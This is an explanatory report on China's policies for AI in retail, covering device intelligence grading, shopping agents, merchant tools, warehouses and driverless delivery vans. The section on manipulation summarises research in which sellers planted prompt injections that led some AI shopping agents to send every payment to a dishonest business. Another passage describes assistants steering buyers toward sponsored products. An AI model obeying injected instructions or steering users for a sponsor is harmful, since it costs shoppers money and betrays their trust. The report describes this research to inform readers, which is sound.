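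An air conditioner from Midea, Gree's competitor, is a better example of AI that changes how a machine runs without any command from the owner. It uses radar to locate people in a room and adjusts its airflow based on their position and the indoor and outdoor temperature and humidity, according to 天极网's *第二十二届中国家用电器技术大会召开，AI家电如何走向实用？*. Independent tests could show whether this makes the room more comfortable or lowers the electricity bill.

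Makers have good reason to use the AI label. Appliance sales fell 4.3% in 2025, to 893.1 billion yuan, as the lift from subsidies faded, according to 新浪网's *家电巨头，狂蹭AI* (2026). For Singles' Day 2026, market researchers forecast a fall of about 14% in online appliance sales, while AI models made up nearly 70% of appliance sales at the retailer Suning, according to 天极网's *双11家电大盘承压，AI家电逆势领跑*. If a shop sold 100 appliances last year, 40 of them with an AI label, and sells 86 this year, 60 of them with the label, its AI sales have risen by half while its total sales have fallen. Relabelling alone could explain that rise.

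Official targets may also encourage looser definitions of AI devices, which would make the targets easier to reach. Shanghai aims for a scale of at least ten million each of AI computers, AI phones and other new AI devices by 2027, under 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案（2026-2027年）* (2025).

### Grading how intelligent a device is

Measure 13 promotes a set of national standards meant to give the label a fixed meaning. Three government bodies launched the series, GB/Z 177-2026, on 8 May 2026. It has two general parts and seven for particular products: mobile devices, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones. Leitech, a Chinese technology outlet, explains the levels roughly as follows.

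| Level | Name | What the device can do |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Response | Carry out fixed commands, such as waking when someone speaks to it |
| L2 | Tool | Use its functions to complete a specific task, given precise instructions |
| L3 | Assistance | Interpret a complicated request, ask when it is unclear, split it into steps, use several tools and remember earlier exchanges |
| L4 | Collaboration | Work with other devices and act on its own initiative; the detailed criteria are still to come |

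An L2 phone might set an alarm for 6 a.m. when its owner asks for one. If the owner instead asks for help catching an early flight, an L3 phone should be able to ask which airport, look up the travel time and then set the alarm. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* that the levels have the same names for every product, but testers adjust the tasks and pass marks to the hardware and to whether the AI runs on the device or on remote computers. L3 glasses therefore need not match the abilities of an L3 laptop.

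An industry association's working group published the first results on 17 July. Sixty-six products reached L3, including 41 computers (37 of them from Lenovo) and 11 mobile devices, while some glasses and headsets reached only L2. The list in IT之家's *人工智能终端智能化分级首批测试结果公布* (2026) shows that the makers commissioned the tests, so the results cover products that companies chose to submit and don't measure how common L3 is among products on sale. Companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and Lenovo also helped to draft the standards, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】AI終端智能化分級國標出爐*. They know the products well, but they also had an interest in setting levels that their own devices could reach.

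The series has little legal force. The market regulator approved it on 30 April as a set of "guidance technical documents" (指导性技术文件), which rank below recommended standards (国家市场监督管理总局, *关于批准发布《人工智能终端智能化分级 第1部分：参考框架》等16项国家标准化指导性技术文件的公告*, 2026). Makers do not have to test their devices or print the grades. But SESEC reports that the industry ministry plans a catalogue of AI devices that incorporates the grades. In the Economic Daily comment *划定人工智能终端“聪明标尺”* (2026), Zhang Linshan and Gong Piming propose linking the grades to the trade-in programme.

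Fridges and washing machines, the subject of the autumn dispute, fall outside these seven product types. They have their own five-level standard, GB/T 28219.1-2025, which took effect on 1 May 2026, as 天极网 explained in *智能家电新国标实施*. Its L1 includes simple remote switching, and its L5 is meant for future machines such as housework robots. An L3 fridge and an L3 phone are therefore graded on different scales, so shop staff and officials need to give the standard's number along with the grade.

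Both scales rate what a device can do, which is only part of what buyers complained about. A fridge could earn a higher grade for understanding speech even if nobody wants that feature. Grades would help more against false claims, because regulators could compare an advertisement with test results. Regulators already punish some misleading AI claims under competition law. In February 2026 they announced a fine of 63,000 yuan for a company whose chat service posed as a Chinese version of ChatGPT, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸多家企業模仿DeepSeek、ChatGPT產品 官方整頓AI仿冒火速開鍘*. All the cases in the announcement concerned software and services. An exaggerated claim about a washing machine's fabric sensor would be harder to judge without an agreed test.

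### Checking certificates and goods

Measure 9 concerns whether goods sold online are safe and genuine. To check China Compulsory Certification online, software compares the certificate number in a listing with the certification records. A seller of unsafe power banks could copy another company's valid number, so the software also has to compare the maker and model. It needs to repeat the check because a certifier may suspend a certificate after the listing goes up. Even if all the details match, the factory may have switched to a cheaper battery after the certification tests, which only an inspection of the goods would reveal.

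The same measure would add a traceable QR code to the safety mark in some product areas, so that buyers can check the item. A counterfeiter can copy a genuine code onto a thousand fakes, and every scan will then lead to a genuine record. If each item has its own code, the system can flag one that is scanned in twenty cities, but not if all items of one model share a code. The guidelines do not specify which kind officials should use. Shoppers can already do a simpler check with ordinary barcodes. The China Consumers Association advised them in October, in *中消协发布“双十一”消费提示* (2026), to scan the barcode on delivery and compare the maker, batch and ingredients with the listing.

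"Authenticate before shipping" (先鉴别后发货) adds a physical inspection. The seller sends the item, for example a designer handbag, to an inspection centre, where staff examine the stitching, materials and serial number. If the bag passes, the centre seals it and forwards it to the buyer. If it fails, the sale is cancelled. The inspection adds cost and delays delivery, so the model suits expensive goods better than cheap ones.

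Inspectors will pass some fakes and reject some genuine goods. If 500 of 10,000 bags are fake, inspectors who catch 95% of fakes and wrongly reject 2% of genuine bags will stop 475 fakes and let 25 through. The share of fakes among the bags that buyers receive falls from 5% to about 0.3%. But the inspectors also reject 190 genuine bags, more than a quarter of all their rejections, and honest sellers will want a way to appeal. The seal matters because fraud can also happen after the inspection, if someone swaps the bag in transit or a buyer returns a fake in place of the real one. An inspection centre that depends on a platform for its income may hesitate to fail too many of the platform's sellers. Regulators could test for this by sending in known fakes and counting how many come back with a seal.

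## Putting AI agents to work in retail

Certificate and authenticity checks help buyers who have already picked a product. The commercial agents in measure 10 are used earlier, while people are still deciding what to buy. Merchants can also use agents, alongside the digital tools in measure 8. Neither measure sets a performance standard for the software, so retailers and officials have to judge how well it works from use and experiments.

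### One purchase, step by step

Liu Xingliang, a technology analyst in Beijing, describes a typical job for a shopping agent in The Straits Times' *China’s Singles Day shopping festival puts AI selling power to the test*: find a washing machine that suits a narrow balcony, runs quietly at night and fits a budget. Suppose the shopper has 2,000 yuan and a gap 60 cm wide. (The prices and measurements in this example are hypothetical.)

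The agent starts with the shopper's message and may also have access to past orders and the delivery address. It should turn the message into conditions that software can check, such as a maximum width, depth, noise level and total price. The shopper gave only the width and price, so the agent has to ask for the rest. If it doesn't ask about depth, it may choose a machine that fits between the walls but blocks the balcony door. It should also ask about the balcony's tap and drain, since product pages don't include those details.

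To search, the agent needs product data that software can read, including dimensions, noise level, stock and delivery areas. Alibaba's assistant Qwen searches a Taobao catalogue of 4 billion products, according to VietTimes' *Làn sóng AI đại lý định hình lại thói quen mua sắm*. Some of those listings are bound to be incomplete or wrong. A seller may leave out the depth, or enter the size of the box instead of the machine, and the agent then rejects a suitable machine or accepts one that won't fit.

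To rank the machines, the agent needs prices, reviews and the conditions from the first step. Ordinary software can remove every machine that fails a condition. The language model is more useful for comparing the rest, for example by finding that several reviewers complain about vibration. If the model does both jobs, it may rank a popular machine first even though, at 62 cm, it is too wide.

The agent needs the shopper's account, including any coupons, and the rules of any trade-in subsidy to work out the real price. Say the machine costs 2,300 yuan, and the shopper has one coupon for 10% off and another for 200 yuan off orders of at least 2,200 yuan. Using the 200-yuan coupon first brings the price to 2,100 yuan, and the 10% discount then cuts it to 1,890. Using the 10% coupon first gives 2,070 yuan, which is over budget and too low for the second coupon. The platform may decide which coupon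 applies first, so the agent should check the total at the checkout before it promises a price. It also can't assume that the shopper has an old machine to trade in.

An AI agent needs permission to spend a shopper's money. IBM's guide *什么是智能体商务？* describes systems in which the shopper authorises the agent in advance and a record is kept for later checks. Cheap, routine purchases can go through automatically, while a person confirms expensive or sensitive ones. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, notes that Google's payment protocol uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for this authorisation. A mandate could cover one washing machine, at no more than 2,000 yuan, before Friday. Without such a limit, an agent that gets no reply from the payment system may try again and buy two machines. The confirmation screen should show the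 model, dimensions, full price and return terms, because a person who sees only "Buy washing machine?" can't catch a wrong choice.

To arrange delivery, the agent needs the address, the courier's free slots and the installation terms. It might book a slot when nobody is at home, or overlook an installation fee that takes the total above 2,000 yuan.

To return a purchase, an agent needs the order record, the seller's terms and a way to book a collection. It may miss the return deadline while it waits for the seller to answer. If a machine is too deep for the shopper's space, the outcome may depend on whether the seller listed the wrong depth, the shopper measured badly or the agent ignored the shopper's size limit. The agent should therefore keep the original request, a copy of the listing at the time of purchase and the shopper's approval. The law on commercial agents determines who pays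 for the mistake.

### A platform's own agent or an independent one

China's large platforms already offer their own agents. Since January 2026, Qwen users have been able to compare goods from Taobao and trips from the travel site Fliggy, then pay through Alipay without leaving the chatbot, according to China Daily's *China plans to foster AI-driven e-commerce* (2026). For the washing machine, a platform's agent would have the stock data, coupons, payment system and order record in one place, which would prevent many of the failures caused by missing access.

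The drawback is a conflict of interest, since the platform may earn more from one sale than from another, and its agent might not search rival shops at all. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues tested how far an assistant could steer people. Across two experiments, 2,012 participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue using either a search page or an AI assistant, and the researchers selected the sponsored titles at random. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), substantially more people chose the sponsored titles when an assistant actively promoted them than when they had ordinary sponsored placement in search results.

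Participants also chose between keeping their book and taking one dollar. They did not value their books significantly less after the assistant had steered them. This is somewhat reassuring, but a mistake over an e-book costs much less than one over a washing machine.

An agent can also influence a purchase through the questions it asks. If it asks about noise but never about running costs, a quiet machine that uses a lot of electricity will look better than it should. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* studies this problem with simulated shoppers, so it provides no evidence of how real people respond.

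An independent agent can compare platforms, which might save the shopper more than any coupon. But it may not have access to personal discounts or current stock levels unless the shopper logs in and the platform allows it, and platforms sometimes block outside agents. An independent agent may not be neutral either, since its maker may earn a commission on what people buy. A consumer body could compare independent agents with platforms' own agents by giving each the same 50 requests and recording the final price, whether the product met every condition, and who paid the agent's maker.

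An agent's measured results also depend partly on who uses it. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) reports that adoption of Wendao, the assistant of the Chinese travel platform Ctrip, was strongest among established Ctrip customers, whereas users of general AI tools are younger and mostly male. A platform that compares its agent's users with everyone else will therefore partly measure the difference between loyal and occasional customers.

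### Use in 2026

JD.com reported that nearly 80 million people sought advice from its assistant, Dongdong, for Singles' Day 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025. The company's own count covers everyone who asked, whether or not they bought anything.

The best-known purchase figure comes from the research firm WPIC Marketing + Technologies. It found that chatbot links accounted for roughly 5% of purchases in October on Douyin, the short-video and shopping platform, and for more than 20% of purchases that people think over, such as supplements, The Straits Times reported. The higher share makes sense because supplement buyers have ingredients and health claims to compare. But a link counts the same whether the chatbot persuaded the shopper or only helped them find a product they had already decided to buy.

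Most people who shop with AI probably still don't let it handle the whole purchase. Diarmuid Gill, chief technology officer of the advertising company Criteo, told China Daily in April that people mainly used AI to find products and compare prices, and that its role in the final decision was still underdeveloped. Officials who count commercial agents under measure 10 should therefore record separately how many give advice, how many fill a basket and how many pay.

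### How shopping agents choose

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop to test what influences an AI agent's choice of product. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on eight types of product, including washing machines. For each type, they generated 500 pages, shuffling the products' positions and randomly changing prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored". These random changes let them separate the effect of a label or position from the effect of the product's quality.

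A product's position had a large effect on how often the models chose it. All three chose products in the top row more often, but they differed on columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 picked 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was about five times as likely to be picked in the middle of the top row.

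The researchers summarised the choices with a conditional logit model. It gives each product a score, *U*, and the chance that the agent chooses product *j* is e^*U_j* divided by the sum of e^*U* over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label from the platform raised a product's score by 1.06. This multiplies the product's e^*U* by about 2.9, which raises a 10% chance of being chosen to 24.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same label raised a 10% chance to 42.6%. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a 10% chance, to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

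The same model can be used to convert the effect of position into a price difference. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to the score, and the price term subtracted 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price. A seller in the top row could therefore multiply the price by e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, and keep the same chance of a sale. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top row was worth only about 17% of the price. A doubled price may well lie outside the range the researchers tested, so the Claude figure is better evidence of a strong bias than of what a seller could charge.

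The agents also made plain mistakes. When otherwise identical products differed only slightly in price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the others, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. A shopper might not mind a slightly lower rating, but has no reason to pay more for an identical product. Errors became less common as the differences in price or rating grew.

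Bansal and colleagues studied agents that also contacted sellers and paid them. They simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The customer's benefit from a purchase was *V* × *F* − *P*, where *V* is the value of meeting the need, *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. By this formula, a washing machine two centimetres too wide would score zero for fit, and the customer would lose the money they paid.

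Their models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-14b and Qwen3-4b. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. In such a market, a washing machine seller would gain more by replying a second sooner than by cutting the price.

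When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better on its normal settings. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many results they had. The ability to search a huge catalogue is therefore a doubtful selling point unless the agent can narrow down the results well.

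Letting agents negotiate is also risky. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which agents negotiated with one another for buyers and sellers. The models differed widely in skill, and some overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals.

### Wording, manipulation and missing brands

Sellers can influence an agent's choices without changing the product. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to suit the buying agent, with instructions not to invent features. The product's share of choices rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But three-quarters of the combinations of product and model showed no significant change, while the share of one iPhone cover rose by 23.6 points with Gemini.

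*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures, in money, how much a persuasive sentence affects an AI agent's choice between two similar products. The researchers used pairs of closely matched headphones and coffee machines. They added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one product in each pair, then raised that product's price in steps, by up to 26%. The sentence's "price-equivalent" is the smallest premium at which the agent chooses that product no more than half the time. For example, if an agent picks it 60% of the time at a premium of 12%, and 40% at 18%, the price-equivalent is about 15%. The researchers varied which product had the sentence and which came first, so that neither could explain the result.

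Researchers ran 113,472 trials on seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, Nova Micro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. At equal prices, six kinds of wording looked equally strong, each winning at least 95% of the time. But their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from 32 to 428 yuan on a washing machine costing 2,000 yuan.

Some of these sentences are useful information if they are true, since a machine may be popular for a good reason. The effect of saying "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" is a clearer sign of irrationality. Both state the same fact, yet this wording had one of the largest price-equivalents. The researchers excluded an eighth language model, Nova Pro, because it failed to answer too often. They also tested Jev, a model that produces a probability for each choice instead of text. Most of the sentences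 had little or no effect on its choices, but the strongest claims of popularity did affect them.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether dishonest sellers could manipulate AI agents. They added fake awards, invented customer numbers and scare stories about competitors to business descriptions. They also tried prompt injection, planting text that looks like an instruction to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tactics. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, injected instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics but was sometimes manipulated by the stronger injection, which claimed that rival restaurants were closed or under investigation.

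If every seller uses such tricks, they may all be worse off. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which recommendation rates fell for all products as manipulation spread. A seller who would rather be honest may still feel unable to stop while competitors continue.

Some brands can disappear from an agent's choices without any manipulation. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, the agents never chose the staplers from Amazon Basics or Arrow. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models. Because people's tastes differ, shoppers choosing from a page of search results usually spread their purchases across several brands. If millions of them rely on the same agent, a brand that it ranks fourth may sell very little. Ben Cavender of China Market Research Group told The Straits Times that brands can suffer when consumers leave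 the shopping to an assistant and the brands' products no longer appear in searches.

The agent's maker can also change the market by updating the model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and its choice of products shifted considerably. A merchant can check for such changes by giving the main agents the same set of requests every month and recording how often each brand appears. If a brand's share drops suddenly while its prices, ratings and stock stay the same, a model update is a likely cause.

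### Remedies and their results

The easiest remedy for position bias is to tell the agent to ignore position, but this had little effect when Allouah and colleagues tried it. Telling the agents to ignore position and put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the platform's label, but some position bias remained. The agents still favoured certain positions when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of product data, so the bias doesn't come only from reading the page as an image.

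Better models make some errors less often. GPT-4o missed the product with the slightly higher rating in 71.7% of trials, far more often than GPT-4.1. The newest models in the study also made almost no errors when the shopper stated a budget, colour or brand. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and error rates may be lower now because current models are much more capable. But progress was uneven even among the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest to manipulate but among the most likely to take the first offer. A retailer should test the exact model it plans to use, and test again after an update.

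Improving the search had a clearer benefit. When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three best matches at the start, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Real platforms don't have perfect search, but they can get closer to it by using ordinary software to remove products that are too wide, too expensive or out of stock.

A developer could also make the agent wait for several offers, shuffle them and repeat the comparison. A washing machine that wins in most orderings is probably a better choice than one that wins only when it is listed first. Buecheler and colleagues balanced positions in this way to measure influence, but they didn't test whether it improves purchases. Repeating the comparison would take more computing time, which is easier to justify for a washing machine than for a tube of toothpaste.

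For costly purchases, Bansal and colleagues favour agents that assist a person who keeps control. Their simulations had no human approver, so they don't show how many errors people would catch. A person can easily spot a price above budget, but won't notice a better offer that the agent never displayed.

### Listings and customer service

The strongest evidence on the merchant's side comes from *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). It analyses seven experiments that a large cross-border sales platform, serving mostly small merchants, ran between September 2023 and June 2024. In six, the platform randomly assigned customers to a service with or without generative AI, and in the seventh it assigned products. Prices stayed the same. The researchers had detailed sales data for five of the seven.

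| Use of AI | What the comparison group had | Sample | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | An automatic message that no service was available | 44,614 customers | +16.3% |
| Interpreting and translating searches | Basic translation | 1.8 million customers | +2.9% |
| Adding product descriptions | Existing human descriptions, if any | 4.8 million customers | +2.1% |
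| Writing varied phone notifications | Standard messages written by staff | 13.7 million customers | +1.6%, possibly chance |
| Rewriting titles for Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | −4.5%, possibly chance |

The chatbot's gain came from more people buying, as the average amount per buyer did not change significantly. Of every 1,000 customers who asked a question, about 60 bought something without the chatbot and 74 with it. Part of the gain may be due to how unhelpful the automatic message was. In further tests, the chatbot performed about as well as human staff. Customers served by the chatbot, with human help when needed, spent 25% more than those with no service and 11.5% more than those served by human staff alone, although the evidence for the second figure is weaker. A shop that already answers questions promptly should expect a gain of less than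 16.3%.

The platform's own analysts assessed the other two uses. They reported that an agent that helped sellers contest disputed card payments raised the success rate by 15%, and that live translation of customer service chats raised satisfaction by 5.2%. They gave no measure of statistical uncertainty for either figure.

More sales could also mean that AI had led people to make poor purchases, so Fang and colleagues checked returns over the following year. Returns fell by 3.9% with the new descriptions and by 11.4% with the notifications, and did not rise significantly in the other experiments for which they had data. Customer ratings did not get worse either. However, some dissatisfied customers may have kept their goods because sending them back across a border was too much trouble.

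The setting limits what a Chinese retailer can conclude. The search experiment involved customers who wrote in Arabic, Japanese or Polish, and nearly half of the products the platform sold itself had little or no written description. A domestic shop with complete Chinese listings has fewer such problems to solve. One of the five authors worked for the platform, and two others served as its consultants during the project. Random assignment protects the comparisons to some extent, but managers chose to test the uses they thought most promising.

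A listing agent is safest when it writes only from verified product data. It can turn "depth 48 cm" into a readable sentence, but if the depth is missing, it should leave a gap for staff to fill. A service agent needs the same data, along with stock, order records and return terms. Without them, it may promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer. Staff should handle unusual complaints and any promise that costs more than a set amount.

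### Livestreams and virtual shopping

An avatar livestream uses a computer-generated presenter to sell goods. The merchant supplies product data and a script, software produces the voice and matching lip movements, and a language model may answer viewers' comments. The livestream can run all night at little extra cost, but it can keep advertising expired discounts unless the system checks live prices before each offer.

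JD.com's avatar livestreams have generated about 250 million euros in trade for more than 100,000 merchants over an unstated period, according to the German trade publication etailment, which cites a Retail Asia report. That is less than 2,500 euros per merchant on average. JD.com's design agent also cuts the cost of producing sales content by up to 99%. Both figures come from JD.com, and the second is a best case. *When Agents Shop for You* offers separate evidence for AI in live selling, citing a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which seller-side shopping assistants raised sales and reduced returns. Those assistants weren't necessarily avatars, so the result doesn't confirm JD.com's figures.

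Measure 10 also promotes "cloud" browsing (云逛街) and "cloud" displays (云展示), which let people look round a shop or inspect goods remotely. In a virtual try-on, an AI model combines a photo of the shopper and a picture of a garment into a new image. Amanda Gao, an office worker in Beijing, told The Straits Times that she uses Taobao's version whenever she shops for clothes and finds it useful and fun. The image can help shoppers judge colour and style, but it can't show whether a waistband is too tight unless the system has accurate measurements of both the body and the garment.

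A shopper buying a washing machine for a balcony could scan the space with a phone and place a digital model of the machine in it. An error of three centimetres could lead to a return, so the system should show its margin of error and ask for a tape measurement when the fit is close. To find out whether virtual tools help, a retailer can offer them to a random half of its customers and compare how many goods each half buys and keeps.

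### Store layout and stock

A retailer can plan a shop's layout with a digital twin. Staff enter the floor plan, shelves and sales, and may add counts of where customers walk. Software then estimates the effect of a change, such as moving the washing machines closer to the entrance. Sales records alone can mislead, because shops tend to put their most popular goods in the best places, so high sales by the door may be due to the goods rather than their location.

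Language models are poor at simulating shoppers. Buecheler and colleagues cite a test on 31,865 real online shopping sessions, in which the best model working from prompts alone predicted the shopper's next action with 11.86% accuracy. The models also tended to buy more than people did. A retailer with 20 similar branches would learn more by changing the layout in ten of them, chosen at random, and comparing their sales with those of the other ten over several weeks.

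Stock control begins with a forecast. A shop that sells an average of four washing machines a day and waits five days for delivery can expect to sell 20 in that time. If daily sales typically vary by about two machines either way, a standard formula adds a reserve of 1.65 × 2 × √5, or about 7.4. The shop should reorder when it has 28 left, which gives it roughly a 95% chance of not running out. AI can improve the forecast by accounting for weather, holidays and planned discounts. A discount that triples sales to 12 a day would use up those 28 machines in less than three days.

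Sales records also leave out demand the shop couldn't meet. If the shop sells out on Wednesday, the records for Thursday and Friday show no sales, and a model that treats this as a lack of demand will order too few next time. The system therefore needs data on when the shelf was empty. A business agent can combine the forecast with current stock and draft an order, but the retailer should cap the quantity the agent can buy without approval, because a misplaced decimal point could turn an order for 30 machines into one for 300.

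## Automating warehouses and delivery

Warehouses handle both shops' stock orders and shoppers' purchases. Measure 7 is meant to combine storage, transport and delivery into one system, and measure 10 adds logistics agents and robots.

### Inside an automated warehouse

The sportswear company Anta opened an automated warehouse in Jinjiang, Fujian province, in early 2024. 王舒嫄 and 连润 (2024) described it in the China Securities Journal report *实探智慧物流 数智赋能让仓库变“聪明”*. Its racks are 24 metres high, with 35 levels and room for 800,000 boxes, or about 12 million items.

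When a box of running shoes arrives, a scanner reads the barcode, and software chooses an aisle and a slot. A stacker crane, which runs on rails between the racks, then lifts the box into place. The crane only follows commands, so AI is more useful for choosing the slot, for example by forecasting that the shoes will sell quickly and should stay near the exit. Anta's cranes, a little over 30 of them, can store or fetch 7,700 boxes an hour. They would need more than 100 hours to move every box once, so placing boxes badly wastes time.

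When an order comes in, a crane or a shuttle, a small vehicle that runs along the levels of a rack, fetches the box. Anta has 224 shuttles, which can move up to 2,200 boxes an hour in and out of a single aisle. Other warehouses use case-handling robots, which drive up to a shelf, pull out a box and carry it to a worker. One maker of these robots claims in a draft Hong Kong listing document that they beat conveyors and older systems on storage density, speed and flexibility, but the company has an incentive to present them favorably because it is selling shares.

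Workers often still take goods such as shoes out of boxes by hand, because goods vary more in shape than boxes do. A robot arm needs a camera and an AI model to decide where to grip each item. A shoebox is fairly easy to grip, but a plastic bag of socks can slip, and its barcode can be hidden from view.

After packing, a scanner reads the address and a sorting machine pushes the parcel into the chute for its district. Ordinary software can read a clean label, image recognition helps with creased or smudged ones, and staff handle the rest. Software can also plan the loading order so that the parcels to be unloaded first go in last. People still do much of the lifting and counting. *2025年中国无人城配车行业白皮书* (2026), a white paper on driverless vans by the Chinese consultancy iResearch, notes that unloading equipment often connects poorly with a customer's existing software, so staff have to check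 the goods by hand.

Automated equipment costs nearly as much when it stands idle as when it is busy. A company of Anta's size can keep its cranes working, but a small seller with half its orders around Singles' Day would pay all year for capacity it needs for a few weeks. Subsidies don't solve this problem. Fuzhou's nine measures for commercial logistics (2025), for instance, cover up to 20% of a logistics firm's annual spending on smart equipment, with a limit of 1 million yuan. Officials should judge whether the money was well spent by how many boxes the equipment moves outside peak periods.

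### The 2025 supply chain plan

Measure 7 endorses a digital supply chain plan that, unlike the guidelines, sets a deadline and a numerical target. Wang (2025) reported in *Promoting Digital, Intelligent Supply Chain Development* that the eight issuing bodies want working digital supply chains in the country's major industries and about 100 leading national companies by 2030.

The plan covers farming, manufacturing, wholesale, retail and logistics. According to the commerce ministry's explanation, retailers should combine data from all their sales channels and pass it to manufacturers faster, and wholesalers should offer storage, finance and recycling as well as goods. The logistics part promotes automated warehouses, guided vehicles and driverless vans, as measure 7 does.

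The supply chain "control tower" is the closest of the plan's ten tasks to a logistics agent. It collects data on orders, stock and transport from several companies, then warns of problems and proposes responses. If a flood closes a road, it might find the 300 orders affected, locate the same goods in another warehouse and book new vans. The system depends on companies sharing accurate stock figures, which they may not want rivals to see. Two other tasks therefore deal with trading supply chain data and preventing leaks. The rest include standards, overseas warehouses and training. The ministry also encourages companies to appoint chief supply chain officers.

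The ministries also intend to develop "centre cities" for supply chains. To find out whether the plan helped the leading companies' small suppliers as well as the companies themselves, a city would need to compare the suppliers' delivery times, stock and costs before and after they joined the system.

### How a driverless van works

The parcel of shoes must now travel from a local depot to a pick-up station near the customer. Most driverless vans make this kind of trip. Their makers describe them as "Level 4", meaning they drive themselves within set areas and conditions without a person ready to take the wheel.

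A dispatch system first chooses a van with enough space and battery charge. If the van runs low on power, the system can send another to take over its remaining jobs. Neolix (新石器), one of the two largest makers, uses AI to assign orders and plan routes. In its announcement for the CES trade show (2026), the company claims a 30% gain in fleet efficiency but doesn't give a baseline.

A worker loads the van, and it drives off on its own. One Neolix design has 12 cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. AI models identify people, vehicles and obstacles, predict how they will move and choose a path, and the control system then steers and brakes. At the station, another worker unloads it.

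Older systems also needed a detailed map of every route. *新石器VS九识，谁能赢下无人车下半场？* (何, 2026), which relies partly on industry insiders under changed names, reports that preparing a new route could take weeks. Newer "mapless" systems work out the road layout as they drive. Zelos (九识, also written Jiushi), Neolix's main rival, says this cut its preparation time from about a month to less than a day, and that about 30% of its new routes use the system. But a van has to stop within centimetres of a loading point, so the last few dozen metres still require local knowledge.

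Some of the hardest situations for a driverless van are ordinary, such as a parked car blocking the station entrance or a delivery tricycle coming the wrong way down a narrow lane. Stopping is often the safest response, but it can block the lane. A remote supervisor then has to guide the van out or send someone. iResearch lists cramped stopping places and sudden obstacles as the main difficulties in parcel delivery, and says the large number of people needed to monitor vans limits efficiency.

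### Permission to use public roads

China has no single national permit for these vans. Cities and some provinces grant access under their own rules. Beijing's system, set out in the city's trial rules for driverless delivery vehicles, has separate stages for testing and business:

1. The city's economy and information technology bureau sets requirements for the vehicle and its abilities, and recognises closed test sites. The market regulator has drafted a standard for the tests themselves, 北京市市场监督管理局's *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第2部分*.
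2. The company tests the van on designated public roads. It may not make deliveries or charge for them at this stage.
3. The company moves on to "commercial demonstration", in which the van makes real deliveries on designated roads.

A joint working group coordinates the process and drafts guidance on the total number of vans. The traffic police design the identification codes, and the city and its districts share the administration.

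Differences in local rules affect which van a company can use and how much work it can do. Most of the entries below come from iResearch's list of these rules.

| Place | Date of rules | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | June 2022 | Cover access, registration and use of automated vehicles; according to 何, the whole city is now open to delivery trials |
| Beijing | February 2023 | Vans use the lanes for bicycles and other non-motor vehicles, at up to 15 km/h |
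| Qingdao | March 2024 | Set conditions for the applicant, the safety operator and the van |
| Hangzhou | April 2024 | Give priority to uses such as delivery and short shuttle trips |
| Guangzhou | November 2024 | Apply the speed and lane rules for non-motor vehicles; favour simple, fixed areas |
| Anhui province | April 2025 | Require both manual and automated modes; limit a first demonstration operation to five vehicles |

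A 10 km trip takes at least 40 minutes at Beijing's limit of 15 km/h, compared with 15 minutes at 40 km/h, which iResearch gives as the usual maximum for driverless delivery vans. Beijing also limits the body to 3 metres long, 1.1 metres wide and 1.7 metres high, an external volume of about 5.6 cubic metres. A van with 6 cubic metres of load space, like those available to order in Qingdao, can't meet these limits.

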